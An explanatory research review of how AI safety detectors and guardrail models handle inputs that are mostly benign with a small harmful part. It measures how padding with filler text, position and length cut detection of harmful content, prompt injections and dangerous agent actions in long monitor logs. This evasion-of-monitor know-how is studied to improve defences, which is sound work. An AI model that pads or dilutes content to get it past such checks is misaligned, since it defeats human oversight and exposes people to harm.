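# How safety judgments behave on inputs that are partly harmful and partly benign

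## Mixed inputs and the judgments made on them

Companies that offer AI systems check much of what goes into and comes out of them for weapons instructions, abuse, fraud and other content their policies forbid. Each check produces a safety judgment about whether the input is acceptable. Software makes most of these judgments because there is too much material for people to read. Here, a detector is any model that scores an input for harm. It may be a small classifier, a larger "guardrail" model trained for the job, or a general language model prompted to give a verdict.

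A mixed input has at least one part that would be harmful alone and at least one part that would be benign alone. For example, a guide to looking after a rented flat might have twenty paragraphs of a hundred words each. Nineteen cover bleeding radiators, clearing drains and getting the deposit back, but the eleventh explains how to make a poisonous gas from cleaning products and get it into the flat next door. By length, 95% of the guide is benign, and anyone skimming it would take it for a household guide. A detector might flag it or pass it, and might change its verdict if somebody added twenty more paragraphs about radiators.

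### What a detector returns

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026), a study of detectors on long texts, defines a detector as a function that labels a text safe or unsafe. The label is usually based on a numerical score. The classifiers in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), for example, end in a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number z to a score between 0 and 1. The detector flags the input if its score is above a cut-off, called the threshold. A score of 0.7 does not necessarily mean a 70% probability of harm.

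A language model that writes "safe" or "unsafe" also yields a score. Before writing, it gives each candidate word a number called a logit. Chen and colleagues subtract the logit for "safe" from the logit for "unsafe", so a positive difference means the model leans towards "unsafe". A sigmoid converts the difference to a score between 0 and 1, with a natural threshold at 0.5.

Iris Content Guard, which the AI company Reflection released in November 2026, is a current example. It takes a user's request, and optionally the assistant's reply, and returns a score for each of fourteen categories of harm. By default, it flags the item if any score reaches 0.5. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) explain in *Iris Content Guard* that the model computes all fourteen scores from its internal state at the last token of the message (a token is a word or a piece of one). The flat guide would therefore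 get fourteen scores for the whole text, with no indication of which paragraph was the problem.

Two rates describe a detector's performance: unsafe recall, the fraction of harmful documents it flags, and the false-positive rate, the fraction of benign documents it flags. Suppose somebody tests a detector on 10 harmful documents and 20 benign ones. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags 8 of the harmful documents and 3 of the benign ones, so its unsafe recall is 80% and its false-positive rate is 15%. At a threshold of 0.7, it flags 6 harmful documents and 1 benign one, so unsafe recall drops to 60% and the false-positive rate to 5%. Some studies, such as the benchmark *TRACE* (2026), report the false-negative rate, which is the fraction of unsafe content that the detector passes, or one minus unsafe recall.

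The best threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. Ovalle and colleagues chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of the safe items in their own test set. At that setting, Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how rare harm is. If 1 request in 100 is harmful, among 10,000 requests the detector would catch about 79 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about one flag in seven would be correct.

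*Beyond Red-Teaming* gives two other ways to set the threshold. One balances unsafe recall against the fraction of benign items that the detector passes, by maximising their sum. The other, a "pessimistic" threshold, is the lowest score that any known harmful example received, so the detector misses none of them. This guarantee covers only those examples. Suppose the gas paragraph alone scores 0.9, the lowest score in the known harmful set, so the threshold is 0.9. If the nineteen paragraphs around it bring the full guide's score down to 0.6, the detector passes the guide even though it contains the same instructions. Dilution is this drop in score when benign material is added and the harmful part stays the same.

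### An assistant has more choices than a detector

Suppose a user gives the guide to an AI assistant and asks for a checklist. The assistant could refuse, make a checklist from nineteen paragraphs and tell the user that it left one out, or make a checklist from all twenty. A detector's verdict on the guide isn't enough to decide among these responses.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI traditionally trained its models either to comply fully with a prompt or to refuse it, which is close to running a detector on the prompt and refusing whatever it flags. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, supplied detailed figures for a circuit to ignite a pyrotechnic charge when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the user asked for the same figures in slightly more suspicious words. The newer method is based on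 the safety of the answer, and trains the model to choose between a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that offers an alternative.

Anthropic takes a similar approach in its published constitution for its assistant Claude. Claude may help with all or part of a task, but should be open about any part it is not doing. It should weigh the probability, severity and breadth of a harm against the benefits of helping, which is different from deciding whether a text contains something harmful. An assistant can condense the flat guide without having judged it harmless, so a study that counts refusals does not measure unsafe recall.

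### Amount, share, position and length

Suppose a detector flags the gas paragraph alone but passes the guide that contains it. Any of three changes could explain the difference: the harmful share fell from 100% to 5%, the text grew from 100 words to 2,000, and the harmful passage now has other text before and after it. Only the amount of harmful material stayed the same, at 100 words.

Three of these properties are tied together by arithmetic. If h is the number of harmful words, L the total length and s the harmful share, then s = h/L, so any two of them fix the third. Here is what some simple edits do to the guide:

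| Edit | Harmful paragraphs | Total paragraphs | Harmful share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Move the harmful paragraph to the top | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Add 20 benign paragraphs | 1 | 40 | 2.5% |
| Replace a benign paragraph with a harmful one | 2 | 20 | 10% |
| Append a second copy of the guide | 2 | 40 | 5% |

The position of the harmful text can change while its amount, its share of the document and the document's length stay the same, but changing any one of those three changes at least one of the others. For example, adding twenty benign paragraphs to a twenty-paragraph document doubles the length and halves the harmful share, so if the score falls, that experiment alone doesn't show which change was responsible. The addition can also change the position. If all twenty new paragraphs go at the end, the eleventh paragraph moves from just past the middle of the document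 to about a quarter of the way in.

Experimenters have to decide which quantities to hold constant. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three open language models numbered lists of sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. In one experiment they fixed the length and raised the harmful share from 5% to 50%, so the amount of harmful text rose as well. For their dilution experiment they fixed the number of harmful sentences and kept adding harmless ones. They reasoned that a ratio combines two counts, the harmful sentences and the total, and hides which one matters. This design does not isolate dilution quite as cleanly as they say, because each added sentence also makes the list longer.

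Chen and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a text's length from the effect of the share of it that is harmful, using two matched sets of inputs. In one, they surrounded a harmful passage with harmless Wikipedia text to reach totals between 256 and 32,768 words. In the other, they repeated the harmful passage to reach the same totals, which kept the harmful share at 100%. Repetition isn't a perfect control for length, since a 256-word passage needs 128 copies to reach the longest setting, which gives the detector 128 chances to catch it. Still, the copies add no new content, and unsafe recall fell far less with copies than with filler, a difference that length alone can't explain. No experiment could also separate the harmful share from the amount of harmful text, because at any given length a higher share means more harmful text.

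Position needs its own control, partly because findings on its effect differ. Chen and colleagues placed the harmful passage at five depths, from start to end, and detectors caught it more often at the two ends than in between. Ghorbanpour and Fraser used prompts of 1,500 tokens that were a quarter harmful, and found the harmful text easiest to catch at the beginning and hardest at the end. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports that most models, when doing a harmless task on harmful text the user supplied, gave harmful responses most often when that text was in the middle. Two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave fewer harmful responses when it was in the middle than when it came first. These studies used different tasks and models, so their results may not conflict. But a comparison between two documents means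 little if the harmful paragraph is at the top of one and halfway down the other.

### Judging the parts and judging the whole

In compositional judgment, the detector runs on each of the guide's twenty paragraphs separately, and a fixed rule combines the verdicts. Chen and colleagues cut a text into segments of, say, 128 words and flag the whole text if the detector flags any segment. This is the any-harm rule; other kinds of pooling take an average or a sum. Holistic judgment gives one verdict on the whole input, which need not follow from verdicts on the parts.

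The any-harm rule seems right for the flat guide. Good advice about radiators doesn't make the gas instructions less usable, because a reader can copy the eleventh paragraph and ignore the rest.

Inputs can also be benign separately and harmful in combination. For example, a photograph of a particular house is harmless, and so is a question from someone coming home late about which way in would make the least noise. Together, they look like a request for help with a burglary. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) uses 167 such pairs of an image and a request. It also swaps in a harmless image, a harmless request, or both, which gives four versions of each item. A well-behaved model should refuse only the original pair.

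No fixed rule for combining safe/unsafe labels can correctly judge both the original pair and the version with both parts swapped. If a detector labels the parts correctly, the rule receives "safe, safe" for both pairs, so it must give them the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them. A compositional judge could avoid this error only if its verdicts on the parts carried more information than a label. These pairs are not strictly mixed inputs, since neither part is harmful alone, but they show that judging parts separately can miss harm that comes from their combination.

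The two approaches also appear in prompts for language models acting as judges. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compares "atomic" prompts, which tell the judge to break a response into individual claims, with "holistic" prompts, which tell it to apply a rubric. The atomic prompt is only roughly compositional, because asking a model to go claim by claim doesn't make it follow a fixed rule for the final verdict.

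Conversely, a judge that reads everything at once may behave much as if it were adding up the parts. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had ten language models decide which of two people was morally better. The models first compared people described by one act each, which gave every act a rating on the Elo scale used in chess. They then compared people described by two acts each. The sum of the two acts' ratings explained 73% of the variation in how the models rated these people. The remaining variation had a pattern. Someone with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong outranked someone with two minor virtues in all ten models, by 35 points on average, although the sums were nearly equal.

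Human judges seem to lean the other way when good and bad are mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite a 1974 study by Riskey and Birnbaum in which the worst deed dominated the judgment and good deeds only partly made up for it. That is closer to the any-harm rule than to a sum. But the study was about judgments of people's characters, so it would be a stretch to base a moderation policy for documents on it.

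### Two senses of monotone

It seems reasonable to require that more harm never lower a detector's score. Two properties make this precise, and a detector can have one without the other. A score is monotone under substitution if replacing a benign part of the input with a harmful one, at fixed length, never lowers the score. It is monotone under addition if adding material to the input never lowers the score.

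Suppose a detector scores a document by the share of its paragraphs that are harmful. The guide has 1 harmful paragraph in 20, so it scores 0.05. Adding twenty benign paragraphs makes that 1 in 40 and halves the score to 0.025, although the gas instructions haven't changed, so the score violates addition. Replacing one of the benign paragraphs with a second harmful one makes it 2 in 40 and raises the score back to 0.05, as substitution requires. The score always satisfies substitution, because at a fixed length another harmful paragraph can only raise the share. With a threshold of 0.04, the detector flags the first document, passes the second and flags the third. The third document scores the same as the first, although it contains twice as much harmful material.

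Counting the harmful paragraphs instead gives 1, 1 and 2, which satisfies both conditions. Counting the benign paragraphs gives 19, 39 and 38, which satisfies addition but violates substitution. Nobody would build a detector that counts benign paragraphs, but it shows that neither condition implies the other. Like the share itself, any score that depends only on the share and gives different values to two mixed documents violates addition in at least one case.

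It isn't obvious that a detector should be monotone under addition, meaning that adding text never lowers its harm score. If the extra paragraphs showed that the guide was a training handout for gas-safety inspectors, and that the eleventh paragraph described a hazard they must learn to recognise, a holistic judge might sensibly lower its score, but a monotone detector couldn't. The advantage of a monotone detector is that nobody can get the gas instructions past it by padding them.

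The distinction between substitution and addition also matters for testing. Ghorbanpour and Fraser's fixed-length experiment, in which the harmful share rises, bears on substitution, and their experiment with added harmless sentences bears on addition. A detector that scored documents by their harmful share would do well on the first kind of test, however long it ran, but anyone could still get harmful text past it by adding enough harmless text.

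## How detection changes as the harmful share shrinks

Most detectors behave somewhat like the share-based score, missing more harmful passages as the benign text around them grows, but the size of the increase varies enormously between detectors. The largest set of measurements is in *LongGuard*. Chen and colleagues took about 15,200 passages, some harmful and some harmless, from 17 public safety benchmarks and padded them with Wikipedia text to eight lengths between 256 and 32,768 words. They first ran a set of detectors over the Wikipedia text and discarded any chunk that any of them flagged, so a detector that flags a padded text is unlikely to be reacting to the padding.

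Each passage appears at only one length, padded once with random articles and once with articles on a related topic. The results therefore compare similar groups of passages at different lengths, rather than the same passage as the text around it grows.

### Unsafe recall from 256 to 32,768 words

The study counts 15 detectors, but these are 13 models. Two of them, both from the Qwen3Guard family, can answer "controversial" as well as "safe" or "unsafe", and they appear twice: in a strict version that treats "controversial" as unsafe and a loose version that treats it as safe. With each model counted once, in its strict version where there is one, mean unsafe recall fell from 76.0% at 256 words to 25.1% at 32,768. Here are six of the models and the mean of all 13, in per cent:

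| Detector | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 33.5 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 14.5 |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64.4 | 47.3 | 17.1 | 21.7 | 25.1 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
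| Mean of 13 models | 76.0 | 63.7 | 44.9 | 32.6 | 25.1 |

Much of the decline happened well before the longest inputs. By 4,096 words, the length of a long magazine article, the mean had dropped 31 of the 51 points it lost in total.

A model's detection rate on short texts is a poor guide to its rate on long ones. At 256 words, PolyGuard was about five points ahead of WildGuard, but at 32,768 words PolyGuard caught half of the harmful texts and WildGuard caught about one in a thousand. Model size doesn't explain the differences. The detection rate fell least for the largest model, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard with 20 billion parameters, but the second largest, LlamaGuard4 with 12 billion, caught just 7.3% of harmful texts at 32,768 words.

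Chen and colleagues say that recall falls monotonically as length increases across all 15 detectors. This is true of the average, but their table has exceptions. NemotronGuardV2's recall rose by a meaningful eight points, from 17.1% at 4,096 words to 25.1% at 32,768. Between the two longest lengths in the table above, NemotronGuardV3 rose from 14.1% to 16.9%, and LlamaGuard4 rose trivially, from 7.0% to 7.3%. None of the three returned to anywhere near its recall on short texts.

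The false-positive rate also fell between the shortest and longest texts in 11 of the 15 rows, including a drop from about 15% to 5% for the strict version of Qwen3Guard-Gen. The four exceptions are the detectors that most often failed to give a readable verdict on the longest texts. The study counts each such failure as an error, whatever the right answer was. At 32,768 words, WildGuard's output was unreadable 39.7% of the time, and its readable verdicts on harmful texts were nearly always "safe".

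The combination of fewer false alarms and more misses on long texts looks more like a general drift towards "safe" than simple confusion, which should make both kinds of mistake more common. A lower threshold for long texts might therefore recover some of the lost recall. How much depends on whether harmful texts still score higher than harmless ones of the same length, which can't be determined from recall at a single threshold.

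### Separating share from length

Chen and colleagues used a control set that repeats the harmful passage instead of adding filler, which helps to show how much of the fall in recall is due to length. Mean unsafe recall fell by 17.9 points with copies, from 85.4% to 67.5%, and by 50.9 points with filler. The gap between the two sets grew from 9.4 points at 256 words, where many passages were already short enough to need some filler, to 42.4 points at 32,768 words. By this measure, roughly a third of the fall occurs even when the whole text is harmful, and the rest occurs only when benign text is added.

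These fractions are rough, because every extra copy gives the detector another chance to catch the passage. Length alone does seem to hurt performance in other tasks. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues report that language models do worse on longer inputs even when they retrieve the relevant information perfectly.

The study also groups the padded texts by harmful share. When the harmful passage made up at least half of the text, detectors caught 73.7% of harmful prompts and 83.5% of harmful responses. When it made up less than 0.5%, they caught 31.7% and 33.6%. The flat guide, at 5%, is between these groups. To get below 0.5%, its gas instructions would have to shrink to fewer than ten words, or the guide would have to grow to more than 20,000. The grouping can't separate the effect of share from the effect of length, because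 the lowest group has to consist of long texts. In a 256-word text, a passage below 0.5% would be a single word.

### The kind of filler

A detector might treat Wikipedia's encyclopaedic tone as a sign of safety, so Chen and colleagues tested six of the detectors with three other fillers. As length increased from 256 to 32,768 words, mean unsafe recall fell from 68.7% to 27.3% in real chatbot conversations, from 83.7% to 49.0% in computer code, and from 71.7% to 38.7% in Chinese text. Each filler had only about 50 harmful texts at each length, so differences of a few points mean little. But recall was higher in code than in the other two fillers at every length reported, perhaps because a harmful request in ordinary English stands out among lines of a program.

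In *LongGuard*, harmful passages were slightly easier to detect among articles on the same subject than among random ones. Recall was between 1.7 and 4.5 points higher, depending on the length. Chen and colleagues suggest that text on a related topic keeps the detector sensitive to risk.

She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, put Wikipedia passages in front of harmful questions and counted how often the verdicts of five detectors changed. Random passages caused fewer changes than relevant ones in three detectors and more in the other two. Relevance probably has a small effect whose direction depends on the detector.

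Whether the filler makes sense may matter more. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a text to take control of an AI system that reads it. The study placed such instructions in up to 600 characters of either a coherent benign document or meaningless padding. One detector's score fell with the document but rose with padding of the same length. A second detector reacted mainly to harmful wording. The planted instructions were polite, so it scored close to zero with both kinds of filler, and dilution could hardly lower the score further.

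The term "dilution" is older than these detectors. *Robustness of Fusion-based Multimodal Classifiers to Cross-Modal Content Dilutions* (2022) used it for added, related content that weakens the effect of the original information. In that study, a language model added text to social media posts that combined a picture and a caption, and classifiers that sorted the posts by their relevance to disaster relief lost 23.3% of their performance. The researchers had trained the language model to cause mistakes, so the result is closer to a worst case than to the effect of ordinary padding.

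### Where the harmful passage sits

The flat guide's gas instructions are in the eleventh of twenty paragraphs, where a detector is more likely to miss them. Chen and colleagues found that detection was better when the harmful content was at either end of a text than when it was in between, and that this gap grew with length. For prompts, the gap was 6.7 points at 256 words and 30.9 points at 16,384. For responses, it grew from almost nothing to 17.9 points.

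In prompts, detectors caught harmful passages more often at the start or end than in the middle, until the longest setting, where recall at the very end dropped from 55.5% to 31.3%. In responses, detection was better only at the start. According to the study, this is because detectors of responses rely mainly on how the assistant's reply begins.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that harmful content was easiest to detect at the start of a prompt and hardest at the end, although one of their three models, Mistral, did slightly better in the middle than at the start on two of the three datasets. The studies may disagree about the end because they define it differently. In *LongGuard* it is the last position in the text. In Ghorbanpour and Fraser's study it is the last third of a prompt that was one quarter harmful overall, so about three quarters of that third was harmful. A detector is unlikely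 to overlook a block that large the way it overlooks one paragraph, and the models in their study also had to list every harmful sentence in it.

### Finding the harmful sentences, and a problem with precision

Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models, each with seven or eight billion parameters. The sentences came from collections of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments, mostly posts on social media. For each combination of settings, the researchers drew 128 random sets of sentences.

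They measured recall, the fraction of harmful sentences that a model listed, and precision, the fraction of listed sentences that were harmful. When they kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200 sentences, both measures fell for all three models. The smallest number of harmful sentences was ten, so the harmful share never went below 5%. Dilution therefore worsened detection even at shares well above those in *LongGuard*'s longest texts.

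Their other main experiment varied the harmful share at a fixed prompt length, and the paper's abstract and body give different impressions of the outcome. According to the abstract, performance peaks when a quarter of the prompt is harmful and declines when harmful content is very sparse or dominant. In the results, however, precision and recall both keep improving up to a share of one half, the highest tested. Only macro-F1 levels off or dips beyond a quarter.

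F1 combines precision and recall into one number (their harmonic mean), and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for harmful sentences and the F1 for harmless ones. Both precision and macro-F1 depend on how common harmful sentences are, even if the detector treats each kind of sentence exactly as before. If s is the harmful share, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = s·r / (s·r + (1 − s)·f).

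Suppose a detector always catches 50% of harmful sentences and always wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. On 1,000 sentences it would do this:

| Harmful share | Harmful sentences flagged | Harmless sentences flagged | Precision | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 25 | 95 | 21% | 0.61 |
| 10% | 50 | 90 | 36% | 0.67 |
| 25% | 125 | 75 | 63% | 0.71 |
| 50% | 250 | 50 | 83% | 0.69 |

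Precision quadruples, and macro-F1 peaks at a harmful share of one quarter, although the detector hasn't changed. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that the peak reflects the models' prior about how common harmful content is. They may be right, but the peak is weak evidence, because a detector with no such prior can also produce one.

The same thing happens in their own data when models judge one sentence at a time. Llama 3 caught about 98% of toxic comments both in the full dataset, where 10.8% of comments are toxic, and in a balanced version with equal numbers of toxic and harmless ones. Its false-positive rate works out at about 30% in both, but its precision was 28% on the full dataset and 76% on the balanced one.

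Recall doesn't depend on the mix in this way, so its rise with the harmful share seems to be better evidence that sparse harm is harder to find, though some of the rise could come from the models flagging more sentences of every kind. In the long lists, the models flagged roughly as many sentences as were harmful, even when they picked the wrong ones. A model that flagged the right number of sentences at random would have a recall of 5% when 5% of the sentences were harmful, and of 50% when half of them were. Ghorbanpour and Fraser report that the models got worse at recognising harmless sentences when half of the prompt was harmful, which fits this explanation.

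They also compared explicit harm, such as an open insult, with implicit harm that a reader has to infer. In 1,500-token prompts that were a quarter harmful, all three models detected explicit harm more reliably. The gap also appears in short inputs. When Qwen 2.5 judged offensive sentences one at a time, it caught 86.6% of the explicit ones and 59.1% of the implicit ones. Because the comparison in long prompts used only one length and one harmful share, it can't show whether dilution reduces detection of implicit harm more. That wouldn't be surprising, since a passage that barely crosses the detection threshold alone could be the first to drop below it when benign text is added.

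### Retrieved documents and surrounding answers

Mixed inputs also arise when nobody is trying to hide anything. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up documents relevant to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. A detector that checks the finished prompt therefore processes the documents as well as the question. She et al. tested five detectors on 6,795 harmful questions, with and without five Wikipedia passages. Adding the passages changed the verdict on 10.9% of questions on average, ranging from 3% for the least affected detector to 24% for Llama Guard 4. On average, 72% of these changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

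On 1,569 harmless questions that sound risky, the passages changed about 14% of verdicts, but most of these changes were corrections. The detectors had wrongly flagged some of the questions, and stopped doing so when the encyclopaedia text was added. She and colleagues call this a benign-context bias. It is the same shift towards "safe" verdicts as in *LongGuard*, and it makes a detector look better on harmless test questions and worse on harmful ones.

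A single passage caused most of the changes, and going from one passage to ten added few. She and colleagues conclude that length is unlikely to be the main cause. In *LongGuard*, by contrast, mean recall kept falling as texts grew to 32,768 words. The two results are easier to reconcile by looking at the harmful share of the text instead of its length. Each passage had at least 1,000 characters, or about 160 words. Adding one passage of that length to a 20-word question cuts the harmful share from 100% to about 11%, and adding nine more cuts it to about 1%, so most of the drop comes with the first passage. Even ten passages near the minimum length make a text of under 2,000 words. The question also came last in the prompt, under its own label, where a prompt detector has a good chance of finding it.

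The number of changed verdicts can understate the damage from extra passages. For Llama Guard 4, the fraction of changes that went from right to wrong rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten. Telling the five detectors to ignore the retrieved text didn't solve the problem. Three changed fewer verdicts on harmful questions, but for four, a larger fraction of the remaining changes went from right to wrong.

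Researchers also use language models to grade other models' answers in safety tests. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that these graders can change their verdict on a harmful answer when benign text surrounds it, even though all the harmful content remains. The size of the effect depended on the grader and on where the benign text was placed. One of the four graders went from missing almost no harmful answers to missing all of them. A grader's misses are harder to notice than a filter's because they make the tested model look safer than it is.

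### Newer models and documents from real use

The detectors in *LongGuard* are open models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. Stronger general models seem to have the same weakness, but on much longer inputs. *Classifier Context Rot* reports that when Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 checked records of what AI coding agents had done, they missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity than without it.

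*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different group than *LongGuard*, tested still newer models on web pages that contain a prompt injection. Most of the planted instructions came from live websites. The researchers kept these instructions unchanged, rewrote private details on the surrounding pages, and made a clean copy of each page without the injection. A detector that flags a page because of its topic or layout will also flag the clean copy, so this design exposes false alarms that an unrelated set of benign pages could miss.

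The paper gives accuracy and the false-positive rate. Because there are as many attacked pages as clean ones, unsafe recall (the share of attacked pages flagged) equals 2 × accuracy − 1 + the false-positive rate. For GPT-6 Astra reading a page's HTML code, recall is 2 × 0.911 − 1 + 0.143, or about 97%, and the false-positive rate is 14%. Claude Opus 5.5 caught only about 80% of attacked pages but wrongly flagged just 4% of clean ones. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to judge between a quarter and a third of the pages. Its false-positive rate on HTML is 6.5% on the pages it answered, but 23.6% if refusals count as flags.

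These results are much better than those of most of *LongGuard*'s detectors on long texts, but they are averages over many kinds of pages and don't show how detection changes as the harmful share falls. The selection of pages may also have inflated the results. Most candidates came from pages that an existing detector had flagged, and a page from a live website was kept only if three language models cast at least four of their six votes for the presence of an injection. Attacks that language models tend to overlook were therefore less likely to be included in the test.

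Other work on realistic documents suggests the same pattern as the artificial tests. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences against prompt injection that do well on short benchmarks do much worse on long papers, résumés, code reviews and email threads. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) notes that existing moderation systems were built for single sentences, and introduces a set of annotated web pages of different lengths for testing them on longer text. The effect of the harmful share is harder to isolate in natural pages than in assembled texts, because a long forum thread about self-harm differs from a short abusive post in many other ways.

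Longer documents can also produce the opposite mistake, false alarms. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) inserted attacks halfway through real emails of 20 to 2,000 words and tested a detector that scores overlapping stretches of 15 words and keeps the highest score. At every length, attacked emails almost always outscored clean ones. At 2,000 words, a randomly chosen attacked email outscored a randomly chosen clean one 99.8% of the time, but at a fixed threshold of 0.5 the detector also flagged every clean email. A 20-word email has two such stretches and a 2,000-word email has about 400, so the longer email is more likely to contain a harmless phrase that scores high. A threshold that rose with the length of the email would have removed most of the false alarms.

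## What happens inside the model when harmful text is diluted

A detector built on a language model usually computes its verdict at the last token of its input, so the harmful passage can affect the verdict only if information about it reaches that token. In most current models, that information gets there through a mechanism called attention.

### A fixed total of attention

For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called a hidden state and updates it layer by layer. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens. At the last token, a head scores every token in the input for relevance, based on patterns learned in training. It then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one using softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all. The head uses these weights to average the information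 at all the tokens and passes the result to the last token.

Suppose that k of the n tokens are harmful, and that a head scores each of them higher than a benign token by d. Only differences between scores matter, so the benign scores can be set to zero. Each benign token then counts for e^0 = 1 and each harmful token for e^d, and the harmful tokens' combined weight is

k·exp(d) / (k·exp(d) + n − k).

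With d = 2, a harmful token gets about 7.4 times the weight of a benign one. Here is the combined weight on 50 harmful tokens for three values of d:

| Total tokens | Harmful share | Weight, d = 2 | Weight, d = 4 | Weight, d = 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 20% | 65% | 93% | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 28% | 74% | 98% |
| 4,000 | 1.25% | 8.6% | 41% | 93% |
| 32,000 | 0.16% | 1.1% | 7.9% | 63% |

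Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by n gives s·exp(d) / (s·exp(d) + 1 − s), where s is the harmful share, so in this simple model the weight depends on the share and not on the length. The gas instructions make up 5% of the flat guide and would get 28% of the weight when d = 2. Adding twenty benign paragraphs would cut that to 16%. A verdict based only on this weight would be monotone under substitution but not under addition, like the score that measured the harmful share directly.

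To keep 65% of the weight at 32,000 tokens, d would have to rise from 2 to about 7.1. Once the harmful share is small, each doubling of the length requires about 0.7 more. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves a general version of this for a single relevant token, whose score advantage must grow with the logarithm of the length to keep its weight from shrinking towards zero. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) shows that if hidden states have a bounded size, a trained head's scores stay within fixed limits. The advantage therefore can't keep growing, and a long enough input will always dilute the head's attention. That input may have to be very long, because the required length grows exponentially with those limits.

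According to the same work, diluted attention does not necessarily change a layer's output. If the benign tokens contribute almost nothing, the harmful signal gets weaker but keeps its direction, and the normalisation step in each layer can scale it back up. A fall in attention is therefore not enough to explain why a model misses a harmful passage.

### From attention to the verdict

Chen and colleagues looked for dilution's effect on the verdict in six of their detectors, using inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. For each harmful input, they added up the last token's attention to each of three parts: the harmful passage, the Wikipedia filler, and everything else, such as the system prompt and the markers around the message. They then averaged each total over all heads and layers.

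As the harmful text was diluted, attention to it fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the detector. Attention to the filler rose, while attention to everything else fell slightly in most detectors. The gap between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits narrowed in all six detectors, and recall fell along with it. In several detectors the gap often became negative, which means a verdict of "safe".

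The drop in attention is much smaller than the 57-fold drop in the d = 2 column. One likely reason is that heads differ. With d = 7, the weight falls only from 99.6% to 63%, and heads like that dominate an average because they start with the most weight on the passage. Another is that models tend to put a lot of attention on a few tokens that carry little meaning, such as the first one. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes these "attention sinks" as taking up a fixed amount of attention, which leaves less for useful tokens at any length.

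When copies of the harmful passage replaced the filler, attention to harmful text was higher at 32,768 words than at 256, and the logit gap showed no systematic fall. This fits the explanation that benign text causes the dilution, but it doesn't explain why mean recall over all 13 models still fell with copies. That fall may come mostly from the seven models that the attention analysis left out.

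To test whether attention, logit gap and recall move together for reasons other than length, the study computed correlations across 48 points, one for each detector at each of eight lengths. A partial correlation measures how closely two quantities move together once a third is held constant, here the logarithm of the length:

| Pair | Correlation | With length held constant |
| --- | --- | --- |
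| Attention and logit gap | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Logit gap and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

If attention affects recall only through the logit gap, attention and recall should be nearly unrelated once the gap is also held constant. The three figures in the right-hand column imply a correlation of about 0.05 in that case, as the explanation predicts.

This is weaker evidence about cause than it looks. The logit gap decides the verdict, so its link to recall is true almost by definition. The link between attention and the gap is more informative, but some other property that differs between detectors could drive both, even after controlling for length. The 48 points also come from only six detectors, three of them built on the same base model, so they are far from independent and the reported p-values (all below 0.0001) are too low. Chen and colleagues describe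 the result as consistent with their causal chain, not as proof of it.

### The heads that pick out the harmful passage

Heads differ widely in how much attention they give the harmful passage, which an average over all heads does not show. Llama-3.1-8B, the base of three of the six detectors, has 1,024 heads. Across the six detectors, the 5% of heads that gave the harmful passage the most attention accounted for 28% to 52% of all the attention it received.

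A head might give the harmful passage a lot of attention because the passage is long, so Chen and colleagues also measured selectivity. This is the attention per token in the harmful passage divided by the attention per token in the filler. In the simple model above, selectivity equals e^d, so a head with d = 2 has a selectivity of 7.4 at every length. Chen and colleagues ranked each detector's heads by selectivity at all eight lengths, averaged the ranks, and kept the top 5%. Most of these heads are between 40% and 70% of the way through the network.

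That location fits other evidence on where a safety judgment forms. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) measured how strongly the last token's hidden state points in a "harmful" direction at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. For harmful prompts, the signal was near zero in roughly the first eight of 32 layers and rose steadily through the middle ones. The selective heads would be in about layers 13 to 22 and could contribute to that rise, though nobody has shown that they do.

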